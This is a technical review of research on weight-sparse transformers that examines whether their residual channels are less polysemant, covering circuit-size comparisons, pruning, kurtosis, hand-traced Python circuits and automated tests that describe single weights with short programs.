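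More training on the same kind of data lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. This may be because a model keeps adding concepts and exceptions as it improves, but circuit size alone is not enough to confirm this.

### The alternative of a smooth penalty

Keeping only the largest weights is a crude way to make a network sparse. But gradient descent can't directly reduce the number of nonzero weights (L0), because a small change to a nonzero weight usually leaves that number the same. To get around this, Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2018) proposed multiplying each weight by a random gate between 0 and 1 that has some chance of being exactly 0. The expected number of nonzero gates changes smoothly as training adjusts those chances, so it can be added to the loss as a penalty.

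Gao and colleagues made two changes to improve this method before comparing it with their own on a toy language-modelling task. They started some of the parameters at zero instead of giving them all roughly the same value. They also kept the penalty from falling below a fixed minimum, because a strong penalty often switched off every weight, after which the model could not learn.

The smooth penalty gave a slightly higher loss than the top-k cut at every level of sparsity. Earlier work on machine translation had found something similar. The top-k cut also sets L0 exactly, while a penalty controls it only indirectly. The loss comparison does not show which method produces channels with fewer concepts.

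### Which part of the method deserves the credit

If the channels of one of these models are readable, sparse weights are only one possible explanation. Gao and colleagues varied many of the other measures, but mostly to see how they affected the loss.

| Measure | Did they vary it? | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| One activation in four kept | Yes | Some activation sparsity helps, too much does harm |
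| Attention heads of size 16 | Yes | More monosemantic heads, on anecdotal evidence |
| Dense bigram table | Yes | Lower loss |
| Attention sinks | Yes | Cleaner attention circuits, similar loss |
| At least four weights per neuron | Yes | Higher loss, unclear effect on interpretability |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | No test reported | Unknown |
| Simplified training data | No | Unknown |

None of these tests measured how many concepts a residual channel represents. The limit on activations is the most serious alternative explanation to weight sparsity, because it also gives individual channels a special role. The training data is the hardest explanation to rule out, because nobody varied it. It could not explain a difference between a sparse and a dense model trained on the same code, but it could make both look more readable than they would be on ordinary text.

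A forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, offers a different argument for weight sparsity, which is that zeroing weights is a straightforward way to ensure that features have few connections and no interference weights, if each neuron and residual channel is treated as a feature. In the residual stream, treating each channel as a feature assumes what needs to be shown, because concepts that share a channel still interfere.

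## Controlled comparisons of sparse and dense transformers

The main evidence that sparse weights make transformers easier to understand is a comparison of circuit sizes. Gao and colleagues searched a sparse and a dense model for the smallest part of each that could still do a set of simple tasks, and the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. This suggests that sparse training concentrates each concept in fewer units. The comparison is weaker evidence that sparse training reduces polysemanticity, because a small circuit can run through channels that also carry other concepts.

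### The tasks

Each of the 20 tasks gives the model a fragment of Python code and two possible next tokens. The table shows five of them.

| What the model has to track | The two choices |
|---|---|
| Which kind of quotation mark opened a string | `')` or `")` |
| How deeply a list is nested | `]` or `]]` |
| Whether a variable is a set or a string | `.add` or `+=` |
| Whether a file's name suggests reading or writing | `'r'` or `'w'` |
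| Whether a loop has one variable or two | `range` or `enumerate` |

The examples come in pairs with different correct answers. In the first task, the two versions differ only in the opening quotation mark.

Gao and colleagues wrote the tasks by hand and deliberately kept them simple. Most of the concepts involved are common in Python, so training should favor representing them cleanly. The tasks mostly leave out rare concepts, which are the most likely to share a channel.

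### How pruning finds a circuit

A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, a single query, key or value channel in an attention head, or one layer's read from or write to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The simplest MLP circuit, in which one neuron reads from one residual channel and writes to one residual channel, has three nodes and two edges.

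A residual channel therefore counts as many nodes. In an 8-layer model, each of the 16 attention and MLP blocks can read the channel and write to it, which makes 32 nodes. Suppose an early block writes "inside a string" to a channel and a later block writes "inside a loop" to the same channel. The circuit for closing strings can keep the first write and drop the second. The channel would then look monosemantic in the circuit, even though it is polysemantic in the full model.

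To decide which nodes to keep, the pruning method gives each one a parameter τ between −1 and 1. The node is on (m = 1) if τ is positive and off (m = 0) otherwise. If x is the node's activation and x̄ is its average over the training text, the pruned model uses

m x + (1 − m) x̄.

A node that is off stays at its average value, so it no longer carries information about the input. The same nodes are on for every token and every example of the task.

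The method then adjusts all the τ values by gradient descent to minimise

task loss + c × (number of nodes that are on).

The function m jumps from 0 to 1 at τ = 0 and is flat everywhere else, so gradient descent can't use its slope. Gao and colleagues therefore use the step function when they run the model, but calculate the gradient as if m were a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve.

For example, let c be 0.0001, the value from which they start tuning, and suppose turning on a node would reduce the task loss at a rate of 0.003. The net benefit is 0.0029. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at its midpoint, so the gradient for τ is about −0.0007 and gradient descent raises τ. The node turns back on when τ passes zero. If the benefit were less than 0.0001, τ would fall instead. It always falls for nodes with constant activations, because fixing them at their averages changes nothing.

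After this search, the researchers choose the number of nodes at which the pruned model exactly reaches the target loss. The usual target is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token. They also rescale and shift the pruned model's output scores because these are often badly calibrated, but they are unsure whether this adjustment is justified in general.

The pruning results depend heavily on the settings, which were tuned over 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task. The learned masks produced far smaller circuits than a simpler method that ranked nodes by their estimated effect on the loss. Even so, a circuit's measured size is only an upper bound on the minimum, since a better search might find a smaller circuit.

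The final measure is the geometric mean of the number of edges each task needs. If one task needs 10 edges and another needs 1,000, the geometric mean is 100. The ordinary average, 505, would mostly reflect the larger circuit.

### Smaller circuits at the same pretraining loss

For the main comparison, Gao and colleagues chose a sparse and a dense model that were about equally good at predicting ordinary code. At any given target loss on the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's.

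They also did the reverse, fixing the circuit's nodes at their averages and leaving the rest of the sparse model intact. This severely reduced the model's performance on the task, so the rest of the model does not contain an equally good substitute for the circuit. It would also be useful to measure how much removing one task's circuit harms unrelated tasks, since the harm should be small if the channels are monosemantic.

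The sparse and dense models seem to have learned similar things, which equal loss alone does not guarantee. Their losses on individual tokens had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.94 for two dense models trained from different random seeds. It is therefore unlikely that the sparse model has smaller circuits only because it has learned a very different part of Python.

Part of the 16-fold difference could come from counting edges rather than nodes. Suppose a circuit has ten reads, ten neurons and ten writes. In a dense model, every neuron connects to all the reads and writes, which makes 200 edges. If each neuron in a sparse model connects to only two reads and two writes, the circuit has 40 edges, a fifth as many, but the same number of nodes. Zhang found that circuits in pruned vision transformers had fewer weights but no fewer nodes.

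Edge counting probably does not fully explain why sparse models have smaller circuits. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* counted nodes instead in a replication on short stories, and the sparse models' circuits were still usually smaller.

Width is harder to rule out as an explanation. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, so a sparse model is probably much wider than a dense one with the same loss, which gives it more channels to divide its concepts among. A dense model of the same width would normally have a lower loss. Stopping its training early could match the losses, but training time also affects circuit size.

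### Sparsity, width and training time

Gao and colleagues also trained models that varied in their total number of weights and in their number of nonzero weights (L0), which ranged from 0.9 million to 14.8 million. They plotted each model's pretraining loss against its average circuit size. They call the models that no other model beats on both measures the capability-interpretability frontier.

| Change | Pretraining loss | Circuit size |
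|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same width | Higher | Smaller |
| Greater width, same number of nonzero weights | Lower | Smaller |
| More training tokens | Lower | Usually larger |

Reducing L0 makes circuits smaller but the model less capable, while more training generally makes the model more capable but its circuits larger. Only increasing the model's width improves both. However, Gao and colleagues describe it as a challenge to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

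The benefit of width is encouraging for reducing polysemanticity, because a wider residual stream has more channels over which to spread concepts. Suppose a model stores 1,000 concepts in 1,000 channels and uses four channels for each concept, so that each channel carries four concepts on average. If the stream doubles in width and each concept now needs only two channels, the average falls to one. The model would have to store 4,000 concepts to keep the average at four.

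A similar argument applies when L0 falls at a fixed width. If each concept occupies fewer channels and the model does not store more concepts, each channel must carry fewer concepts on average. But the loss also rises, so the model may be representing less.

Both arguments assume that circuit size is a good measure of channels per concept throughout the model. This is doubtful because the measure counts edges and covers only 20 simple tasks. The argument from width also needs an estimate of how many new concepts the wider model stores, which Gao and colleagues do not provide.

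### What circuit size misses

Circuit size often cannot show whether a channel represents concept A alone or both A and B, as in the introduction's packed layout. If B never occurs in the task's examples, the circuits that use A can be the same size in both cases.

If two concepts share a residual stream channel and both vary within the same task, the model may need extra connections to tell them apart, which can make the circuit larger. Circuit size is therefore somewhat sensitive to polysemanticity, but only among concepts that occur together in the task's examples.

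Circuit size does not measure the kept nodes' connections to the rest of the model, where their other uses would appear. The researchers released their pruned circuits, so one could start by counting how many of the 20 tasks use each residual channel. This count would not be conclusive, because two tasks may use a channel for the same concept, such as being inside brackets. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests the meaning of single weights in sparse and dense models, which comes closer to counting concepts than measuring circuit size does.

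Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not entirely monosemantic, especially for more complex tasks. Concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also have other functions. They judge this to be much less common than in dense models, but do not report a count for either kind of model.

They did run one test of what individual nodes represent. In each circuit, they replaced every node's activation with one of two values, depending on whether it was above or below a threshold. If each node only signalled whether a single concept was present, this should have raised the task loss only slightly, but the average loss rose from 0.15 to between roughly 0.25 and 0.5, depending on the model.

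Wider models generally tolerated this change better, which agrees with the results for circuit size. But at a fixed total number of weights, models with more nonzero weights tolerated it better, which is the opposite of the trend for circuit size. This may be because channels in sparser models more often carry two concepts with opposite signs, which requires at least three values: positive, negative and near zero.

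However, a monosemantic channel can also need three values. For example, one node in the bracket task distinguishes between being outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. The results were also very noisy, so they are not good evidence that sparsity increases polysemanticity. But they show that making weights sparser does not improve every measure of interpretability.

### Kurtosis in sparse models

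Kurtosis provides evidence about the residual stream itself. Gao and colleagues found that kurtosis in the final residual stream rises as L0 falls or as the total number of weights grows. They plot the logarithm of the average kurtosis. If this is the natural logarithm, the averages range from roughly 10 to 70, compared with 3 for random directions.

They interpret this as evidence that sparse weights produce sparse activations, meaning that at each token a few channels have large values and the rest are close to zero. They also think sparse activations tend to accompany better features. But a few outlier channels that are large at every token would also raise kurtosis.

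Even one such channel could produce values in this range. Suppose it accounts for a share p of the stream's total squared size, and the other channels follow a bell curve. With d channels, the kurtosis is approximately

p²d + 3(1 − p)².

If p is 10%, this gives about 13 for 1,024 channels and 43 for 4,096. Kaul and colleagues likewise calculate that the kurtosis caused by one dominant outlier grows in proportion to width. The rise in kurtosis with the total number of weights might therefore come from width alone. The rise in kurtosis as L0 falls is better evidence, because the total number of weights can stay fixed.

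The learning rate could explain part of that rise. He and colleagues found that higher learning rates produce larger outliers. In one 125-million-parameter model, raising the maximum rate from 0.0004 to 0.001 increased the average kurtosis from 46.7 to 61.4. The sparse training method multiplies the learning rate by 1/√L0, so cutting L0 by a factor of 16 quadruples this multiplier. The actual difference in learning rate may be smaller or larger, since Gao and colleagues also searched for the best rate in each experiment.

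The unusually large ε in their AdamW optimiser suggests the opposite, because it weakens the rescaling that produces outliers in dense models. When He and colleagues raised ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵, the average kurtosis of the same 125-million-parameter model fell from 61.4 to 43.6. In a 7-billion-parameter model whose kurtosis had averaged more than 600 across layers, the change reduced the peak to below 10 but made training considerably slower.

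Gao and colleagues set ε to 0.1, another 10,000 times larger. This makes outliers caused by Adam less likely, though the effect depends on the size of the gradients. They also tried values of 0.001, 0.01 and 1, but reported only the loss, so we do not know how ε affected kurtosis in their models.

Other causes of outliers remain, including RMSNorm's separate gain for each channel. Kaul and colleagues found that the largest weights in their models were attached to the outlier channels. If this also happens early in sparse training, keeping only the largest weights would tend to preserve those channels' connections.

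Outliers may carry some meaning. *S2D* (2026), a paper on making models easier to compress, reviews similar evidence and concludes that the main directions in a model's weights are meaningful but that their extreme sizes are mostly artifacts of the optimiser.

Several measurements could distinguish sparse activity from permanent outliers. Suppose two streams each have 1,000 channels, with ten active at any given token. In one stream, the active channels are a new random set at each token, while in the other they are always the same ten, with values that vary slightly around 1.

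| Measurement | Changing set of channels | Same ten channels |
|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis across channels at one token | 98 | About 98 |
| Kurtosis of the channels' average sizes, as defined by He and colleagues | 1 | About 100 |
| Cosine similarity between the streams at two tokens | About 0.01 | About 1 |
| Kurtosis of one active channel across tokens | 98 | About 3 |

Only the last three of the four measurements can distinguish the two streams. A random rotation would not help the first measurement distinguish them, because it would lower that measurement to about 3 for both. The difference would be less clear in real streams, since some concepts are much more common than others and the channels for the common ones would have larger average sizes. Researchers could also remove the few channels with the largest average sizes and check whether kurtosis still rises as L0 falls.

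Gao and colleagues do not report these controls. It is somewhat reassuring that they measured near the end of the model, because He and colleagues found that the most extreme outliers rarely occur in the final layers. But a measurement there is a poor guide to the middle of the model, where outliers may be worse and the channels may represent different things.

Even if the controls ruled out outliers, high kurtosis would not show that a channel represents only one concept, because a rarely active channel can still represent several rare concepts.

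### Weight sparsity and activation sparsity

Gao and colleagues also varied the limit on activations while holding L0 and the total number of weights constant. Somewhat sparser activations improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size. Beyond a certain point, further sparsity gave results that other settings beat on both measures.

Too strict a limit on active units may leave a model with too few to represent everything it needs at a token. With one channel in 100 active, for example, a layer could read only about 20 of 2,048. The model might then have to combine several concepts in one unit, like the neuron in the earlier example that predicts better if it responds to two features instead of one.

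Gao and colleagues conclude that weight sparsity lets a model have more active units without its features becoming polysemantic. This is plausible because a neuron with few connections cannot easily combine many channels, however many are active. But the experiment they cite measures loss and circuit size, so it does not directly show that the features stayed monosemantic.

The main comparison of circuit sizes does not show whether sparse weights or sparse activations matter more, because the paper does not specify whether the dense model had the same limit on activations. A clearer test would be to train four models on the same code: one with sparse weights, one with sparse activations, one with both and one with neither. If sparse weights reduce polysemanticity by themselves, each residual channel should represent fewer concepts in the model with only sparse weights than in the model with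 neither, at the same width and a similar loss.

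## Circuits traced by hand, channel by channel

Gao and colleagues traced three circuits by hand to find out what their channels represent, which can't be determined from a circuit's size. They spent about one researcher-day on each circuit. They removed nodes that the pruning algorithm had kept but that had almost no effect, and described what each remaining node responds to. They then checked the descriptions with activation patching, which replaces a node's activation with its value on a different input.

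On the tasks studied, the residual channels in the hand-traced circuits have clear meanings, but there is much less evidence that these channels mean nothing else in other code.

### Closing a string

The model has to end a Python string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. The opening mark arrives as part of a token, either `("` or `('`, and the circuit works in four steps:

1. The embedding marks double quotes in one residual channel and single quotes in another. These are channels 205 and 207.
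2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer turn this into two new signals. Channel 985 becomes a quote detector, which is positive at both tokens. Channel 460 becomes a quote type classifier, which is positive at `("` and negative at `('`.
3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the quote detector as its key and the type classifier as its value. It therefore attends to the opening quote and copies the quote's type to channel 83 at the last token.
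4. A positive value in channel 83 raises the score of `")`, and a negative value raises the score of `')`.

Suppose the attention score is 6 at the opening quote and 0 at nine other tokens. The softmax then gives the opening quote e⁶/(e⁶ + 9) of the attention, or about 98%. If the value is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single quote, channel 83 receives about 0.98 or −0.98. In a longer string with 200 other tokens, the opening quote's share falls to 67%, which weakens the signal but doesn't change its sign.

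The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges, few enough to draw in full. The nodes are four reads and three writes of residual channels, two neurons, and one query, one key and one value channel. OpenAI reports that the model fails at the task without these edges.

The query has the same positive value at the last token of every example, so Gao and colleagues treat it as a constant. Across the code in their training data, fixing the query at a constant raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero, so a constant preserves about 82% of the query's benefit. The remaining 18% suggests that the query also varies in useful ways outside this task.

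Channels 460 and 83 both use positive values for one kind of quote and negative values for the other. This is the easiest way for two concepts to share a channel, as the theory predicted. But the two concepts are closely related, so it is reasonable to count them as one, the type of quote. This would be clear polysemanticity only if the two signs represented unrelated concepts.

### Counting brackets

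In the second task, the model has to close a flat list with `]` and a nested list with `]]`. The circuit comes from a model that OpenAI says has 475 million parameters, about four times as many as the model for the string circuit. OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* provides a version that anyone can run.

The embedding of the token `[` writes to residual channels 759, 826 and 1711. One concept therefore occupies three channels, even in a circuit that the researchers chose for its apparent simplicity. A value channel in layer 2 sums the three to make a single open-bracket detector.

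The attention head that contains this value channel has a near-zero query and constant keys, so it attends equally to all tokens up to the current one. It averages the open-bracket detector over the context and writes the result to channel 1249, which Gao and colleagues describe as the nesting depth.

A second head, in layer 4, turns the average into a yes-or-no signal. Its query depends on channel 1249, and it has an attention sink with a very high score. If the average is low, nearly all the attention goes to the sink and the head writes almost nothing. If the average is high, the attention goes to the tokens and the head writes a positive value to channel 1079, which leads the model to predict `]]`.

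A small example with invented numbers shows where this goes wrong. Let the detector be 1 at each `[` and 0 at every other token. If there are n tokens and b of them are open brackets, the average is a = b/n. Let the second head's attention score be 200a at every token and 30 at the sink. The share of attention that goes to the tokens is then

n e²⁰⁰ᵃ / (n e²⁰⁰ᵃ + e³⁰).

| Context | Tokens | Open brackets | Average in channel 1249 | Attention to tokens | Prediction |
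|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 5% | `]` (correct) |
| Short nested list | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | Nearly 100% | `]]` (correct) |
| Long nested list | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.1% | `]` (wrong) |
| Short flat list after a four-token comment containing `[` | 12 | 2 | 0.167 | 99.7% | `]]` (wrong) |

The long nested list has as many open brackets as the short nested list, but its extra numbers and commas lower the average to below that of the short flat list. In the last row, the stray bracket in the comment raises the average because the first head cannot distinguish it from one in the list.

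Gao and colleagues predicted two failures from the circuit and then produced them. Adding the comment "Don't get distracted:" followed by an open bracket made the model close a flat list with `]]`. To produce the second failure, they tested lists of up to about 70 elements. On long nested lists, even the unpruned model switched from `]]` to `]`, and its errors followed the decline of channel 1249.

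This is the strongest evidence for any of the three descriptions. The researchers did not need the long lists to find the circuit, and they probably could not have predicted when the full model would fail from a wrong account of channel 1249.

The long-list attack also works on dense models of similar ability, which suggests they too may average over the context. But it doesn't show that they have a channel like 1249, since a dense model could spread the same average over many channels. Dense models also make bracket errors that dilution is unlikely to explain. *Failure by Interference* (2025) tested language models on short prompts that required between one and four closing parentheses. Every model was perfect with one or two, but all the GPT-2 models scored 0% with four.

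The attack also shows that channel 1249 holds something closer to the share of tokens so far that are open brackets than to nesting depth. A value of 0.1 could come from a flat list in a short context or a nested list in a long one. This makes the channel ambiguous about depth but not polysemantic, because a single quantity explains the value in both cases. The two descriptions agree on lists of similar length, so someone who looked only at typical examples could easily choose the wrong one.

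### Tracking the type of a variable

In the third task, the variable `current` starts as either a set (`current = set()`) or an empty string (`current = ""`). Several lines later, the model has to predict whether `current` is followed by `.add`, which works on sets, or `+=`, which works on strings.

A token can receive information only from earlier tokens. When the model processes the first `current`, it has not yet reached `set()` or `""`, so it cannot store the type there. Gao and colleagues believe that it attaches the name to the type instead:

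1. A head in layer 4 copies the embedding of `current` to the token `set()` or `""`.
2. When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the name as both query and key. It attends to the token that now carries the same name and copies the type from it.

The two heads use four query-key channels and three value channels. Gao and colleagues describe this circuit with less confidence than the other two and do not assign each channel its own meaning. They present it as a case where the overall procedure is understandable but the individual activations are only partly disentangled.

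The layer 6 head uses three query-key channels to match the name. The name never changes in this version of the task, so the circuit does not show how those channels represent other names. The model's vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, and each head has only 16 channels of each type. If the same head also matches other variables, it has too few channels for each name to have its own. Names would have to share channels in different combinations, much as concepts do in the pair-coding scheme, and the attention channels would be polysemantic however sparse the weights were.

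The residual stream is under less pressure because it has far more channels than one head. But the heads read the names from it, and the embedding can also distinguish names by combinations of channels. Gao and colleagues identify this circuit's attention channels but not the residual channels that supply them, so the case is only indirect evidence about the residual stream.

### Magnitudes and the binarisation test

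Channel 1249 carries information in how large its value is, not only in whether it is active. This matters for interpretation because a full explanation of such a channel has to account for its size as well. The previous section's two-value test, known as binarisation, measures how much a circuit depends on these differences. It rounds each node's activation x as follows:

ψ(x) = ℓ if x < (ℓ + r)/2, and r otherwise.

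Each node has its own ℓ and r. To choose starting values, Gao and colleagues tried thresholds a quarter, half and three quarters of the way between the node's lowest and highest activations. For each threshold, they took the average activation on either side, and they kept the pair of averages that did the least damage. They then trained the values while gradually changing ψ from a function that leaves x unchanged into a sharp step.

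The type classifier in channel 460 would lose information under this test, like the three-level node in the bracket task, because it distinguishes double quotes, single quotes and everything else. Key channels often increase steadily through the context so that a head attends more to recent tokens, and two values cannot represent a steady increase.

Oddly, a higher L0 generally helped circuits survive binarisation, possibly because channels in sparser models more often carry two concepts with opposite signs. The bracket task suggests another explanation. A model could represent "outside a list", "in a flat list" and "in a nested list" as three levels of one channel, or it could use two on-off channels, one for being in any list and one for being in a nested list. The two on-off channels survive binarisation, but they need more weights because layers have to write to and read from an extra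 channel. A strict limit on L0 would then favour the single channel with three levels.

If positive and negative values of a channel represent unrelated concepts, sparser models are more polysemantic in that respect. If sparser models only represent more levels of the same concept, they are no more polysemantic, just harder to describe in terms of on and off. The test cannot distinguish these explanations because it measures the loss after rounding, not what the values represent. One could collect examples of strongly positive, weakly positive and negative activations for each node that the test damages, and check whether the examples share a theme.

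### Other uses of the same channels

Gao and colleagues also checked whether the nodes in the string circuit keep their meanings on the training code in general, and found that some but not all of them are exactly monosemantic there. Their example is layer 10's write to channel 83. Over its whole range of activations, it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere. They say they cherry-picked this node and that others are less clean.

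Even this example covers only what one layer writes to the channel. To find out whether the channel itself is monosemantic, researchers would have to examine the sum of all the layers' writes at different depths.

Attention layers 2 and 3 both write to channel 1249, and their writes are highly correlated on both the bracket task and general code. Setting layer 3's write to zero raised the loss on general code by 0.004 nats per token. Replacing it with a linear function of layer 2's write raised the loss by only 0.0007, preserving about 82% of the write's benefit. The two layers therefore seem to write mostly the same thing. The remaining 18% might come from a second concept or from a more complicated version of the first, and the test does not cover any other layers that write to the channel.

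Gao and colleagues used this result to justify simplifying the bracket circuit by removing layer 3's write and scaling up layer 2's to compensate. They did something similar for channel 1079, where scaling up layer 4's write made the circuit's last MLP layer unnecessary. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition if the components are not redundant. The simplified diagram has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but it leaves out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7.

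The number of connections that a circuit's parts have to the rest of the network is another clue to how much else they do.

| Parts counted | Number of parts | Total edges | Edges per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| String circuit: neurons and attention channels | 4 | 41 | 10 |
| Variable-type circuit: attention channels | 7 | 100 | 14 |
| Bracket circuit: main channels | 6 | 283 | 47 |
| Bracket circuit: parts left out of the diagram | 59 | 1,217 | 21 |

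Only 9 of the 41 edges in the first row belong to the string circuit. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that one could understand this circuit without examples of the task. They expect that to be difficult for the bracket circuit and possibly for the variable-type circuit.

An edge outside the circuit need not involve another concept. A neuron that detects quotes could have further connections for other tokens that open strings. But the 41 edges understate the number of ways the residual channels can be shared, because they include only the connections of the two neurons and the two attention components. The total leaves out any other unit that reads or writes channel 460. A single connection may also have several uses. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* used automated descriptions to examine single weights in the string circuit, and found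 some whose function depends on the preceding tokens.

The three cases show that a sparse transformer can have residual channels with meanings clear enough to predict its mistakes, but not how common such channels are. Gao and colleagues chose 3 of their 20 tasks because they seemed simple, and the circuits became less tidy as the tasks got harder. The team did not trace dense circuits in the same way, so the cases cannot show that the sparse model's channels carry fewer concepts than a dense model's. A label can also fit a pruned circuit without fitting the full model, as *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* found for several nodes in other sparse models.

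After removing dead nodes, Gao and colleagues chose residual channels at random rather than by hand, and showed code excerpts for four of them. They used each channel's value as a layer reads it, which includes everything earlier layers have written to the channel and so is more relevant to polysemanticity than a single layer's write. They judged random nodes to be "somewhat interpretable", but noted that models this small are unlikely to represent very complex concepts. Each channel has three excerpts from near the 5th percentile of its activation and three from near the 95th, so a concept that produced more extreme values on, say, 1% of tokens would not appear. There is no matching sample from a dense model, so we can't tell whether its channels would look less interpretable.

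## Automated tests of single weights on general text

Tracing a circuit by hand takes about a day and covers only the examples of one task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) used automated tests to answer a narrower question, whether a single weight has one describable use across ordinary text. In two sparse transformers, 10% to 15% of the nonzero weights passed the strictest test, versus 1.5% or less in two dense ones.

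The test scores individual connections rather than residual channels. Nobody appears to have compared weight-sparse and dense transformers by scoring their residual channels on general text, so the evidence about polysemanticity in the residual stream is indirect.

### From a weight to a short program

The pipeline handles one weight at a time:

1. Set the weight to zero and run the original and the altered model on the same text. At each token, measure how far apart their predictions are, using the KL divergence, which is zero if the predictions are identical.
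2. Collect the tokens that account for 90% of the total divergence, with eight tokens of context on either side.
3. Show these to a language model (Gemini 3 Flash) and ask for a short Python program that returns "true" at tokens of this kind. Repeat until there are 100 candidate programs.
4. For each program, delete the weight everywhere except at the tokens where the program returns "true", and measure the loss.
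5. Keep the program with the best score.

For example, one weight in OpenAI's sparse Python model connects residual channel 690 to neuron 1203 of layer 6. The program for this weight returns "true" if the token is `import` or `from`. Restoring the weight at those tokens alone recovered its entire effect on the loss.

Let CE₀ be the loss of the unmodified model and D the increase in loss when the weight is missing everywhere. CE_f is the loss when the weight is present only where program f returns "true", and CE_¬f is the loss when it is present only where f returns "false". Then

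recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀)/D,

inverse = 1 − (CE_¬f − CE₀)/D,

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse).

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim call a weight interpretable if its best program scores at least 0.75 and returns "true" at some tokens but no more than 50% of them. Suppose the loss is 2.0000 with the weight and 2.0010 without it, so that D is 0.0010. Three programs might do as follows:

| Program returns "true" at | Share of tokens | CE_f | CE_¬f | Recovery | Inverse | Score | Result |
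|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `import` or `from` | 1% | 2.0001 | 2.0008 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Passes |
| `import` only | 0.6% | 2.0005 | 2.0005 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Fails |
| Every token | 100% | 2.0000 | 2.0010 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Fails the 50% cap |

The inverse rarely changes the result, although it is meant to catch programs that are too broad. In most published examples, recovery and inverse add up to about 1, because a weight's effect at one token depends little on whether the weight is present at other tokens. The score is then roughly the share of the weight's net effect that falls on the chosen tokens, and only the cap rules out very broad programs. A program that picks half of all tokens at random would score about 0.5, so the threshold of 0.75 is well above chance.

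### Results on new text

Because a program might fit quirks of the text it came from, the researchers cut each body of text into 12 slices, used the first to write and choose programs, and scored those programs again on the others. They call a weight "robustly" interpretable if its average score over ten new slices is at least 0.75 and clearly above what they would expect from an uninterpretable weight with equally variable scores.

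They tested OpenAI's model, a sparse and a dense model that Drori trained on simple stories for *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on varied text. The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Same text | One new slice | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Stories, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
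| Stories, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the ICML 2026 abstract of the same study, gives ranges of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. These ranges match the column for one new slice. The robust rates are about half as high for the sparse models and at most a sixth as high for the dense ones.

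Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that stricter testing widens the gap between sparse and dense models. For the two story models, the gap widens as a ratio, from 1.6 to 6.4, but stays almost the same in percentage points, at 8.2, 8.2 and 8.1. The robust difference is more than six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to come from the choice of weights.

The study also measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores between weights that remains after subtracting the variation caused by the choice of text. For example, if the scores had a variance of 0.10 and the choice of text accounted for 0.015 of it, reliability would be 85%. Reliability was around 85–90% for the sparse models and 47% for Pythia, so about half of the variation in scores between Pythia's weights came from the choice of text.

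The order of the models is more informative than the absolute rates. The rates changed by up to about 30 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or GPT-4o wrote the programs instead, and stronger program writers found more interpretable weights. But the four tested models stayed in the same order, as they did at other thresholds and with fewer candidate programs. The programs for the sparse story model were also no more elaborate than those for its dense counterpart, with median lengths of 162 and 164 characters.

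### Nine weights into one neuron

Neuron 1863 in OpenAI's model responds mostly to numbers, so its activations alone would suggest a digit detector. It has nine nonzero input weights, each from a different residual channel, and the pipeline wrote a separate program for each. Some pick out one-digit numbers, others two-digit or three-digit numbers, and the rest pick out numbers in general or something else.

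The neuron's label is reasonable because numbers of different lengths are closely related, but it leaves out that the neuron combines several narrower signals. This makes it harder to count channels per concept. The model spreads the concept "number" over as many as nine channels, but if "two-digit number" is a separate concept, one or two channels may be enough for it. The programs do not show what else those nine channels carry.

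A neuron in the sparse story model has a less tidy set of inputs. It is most active on verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced", and it has 86 nonzero input weights. The researchers examined the 20 with the largest effects at any single token:

| Where the weight matters | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Verbs of speech, which raise the neuron's input | 6 |
| Verbs of thought, such as "believed", which lower it | 3 |
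| "would" and "could", which lower it | 1 |
| Commas and full stops between clauses | 7 |
| Narrower patterns, such as the word "as" | 3 |

Not all of these descriptions pass the test. The description for "would" and "could" recovers only 27% of its weight's effect, but the researchers accepted it because it fits the roles of the neighbouring weights. The other 66 weights had effects too small to analyse.

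The results are also mixed for neuron 2790, a single-quote detector in the string-closing circuit that Gao and colleagues traced by hand. Its weight from channel 205, one of the two channels where the circuit begins, scored 0.98 on general Python code, but its weight from channel 316 scored only 0.34. So even a neuron with a clear role in a small circuit can have inputs that no short program describes well.

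### Is the comparison with dense models fair?

Only the two story models form a matched pair. OpenAI's model learned Python, where fixed keywords such as `import` suit short programs, while Pythia learned much more varied text, so the difference between 15.0% and 0.4% is weak evidence about sparsity by itself. The story models' 9.6% and 1.5% are a better comparison, but the study reports only the sparse model's loss (2.98), so the two may not be equally good at predicting stories.

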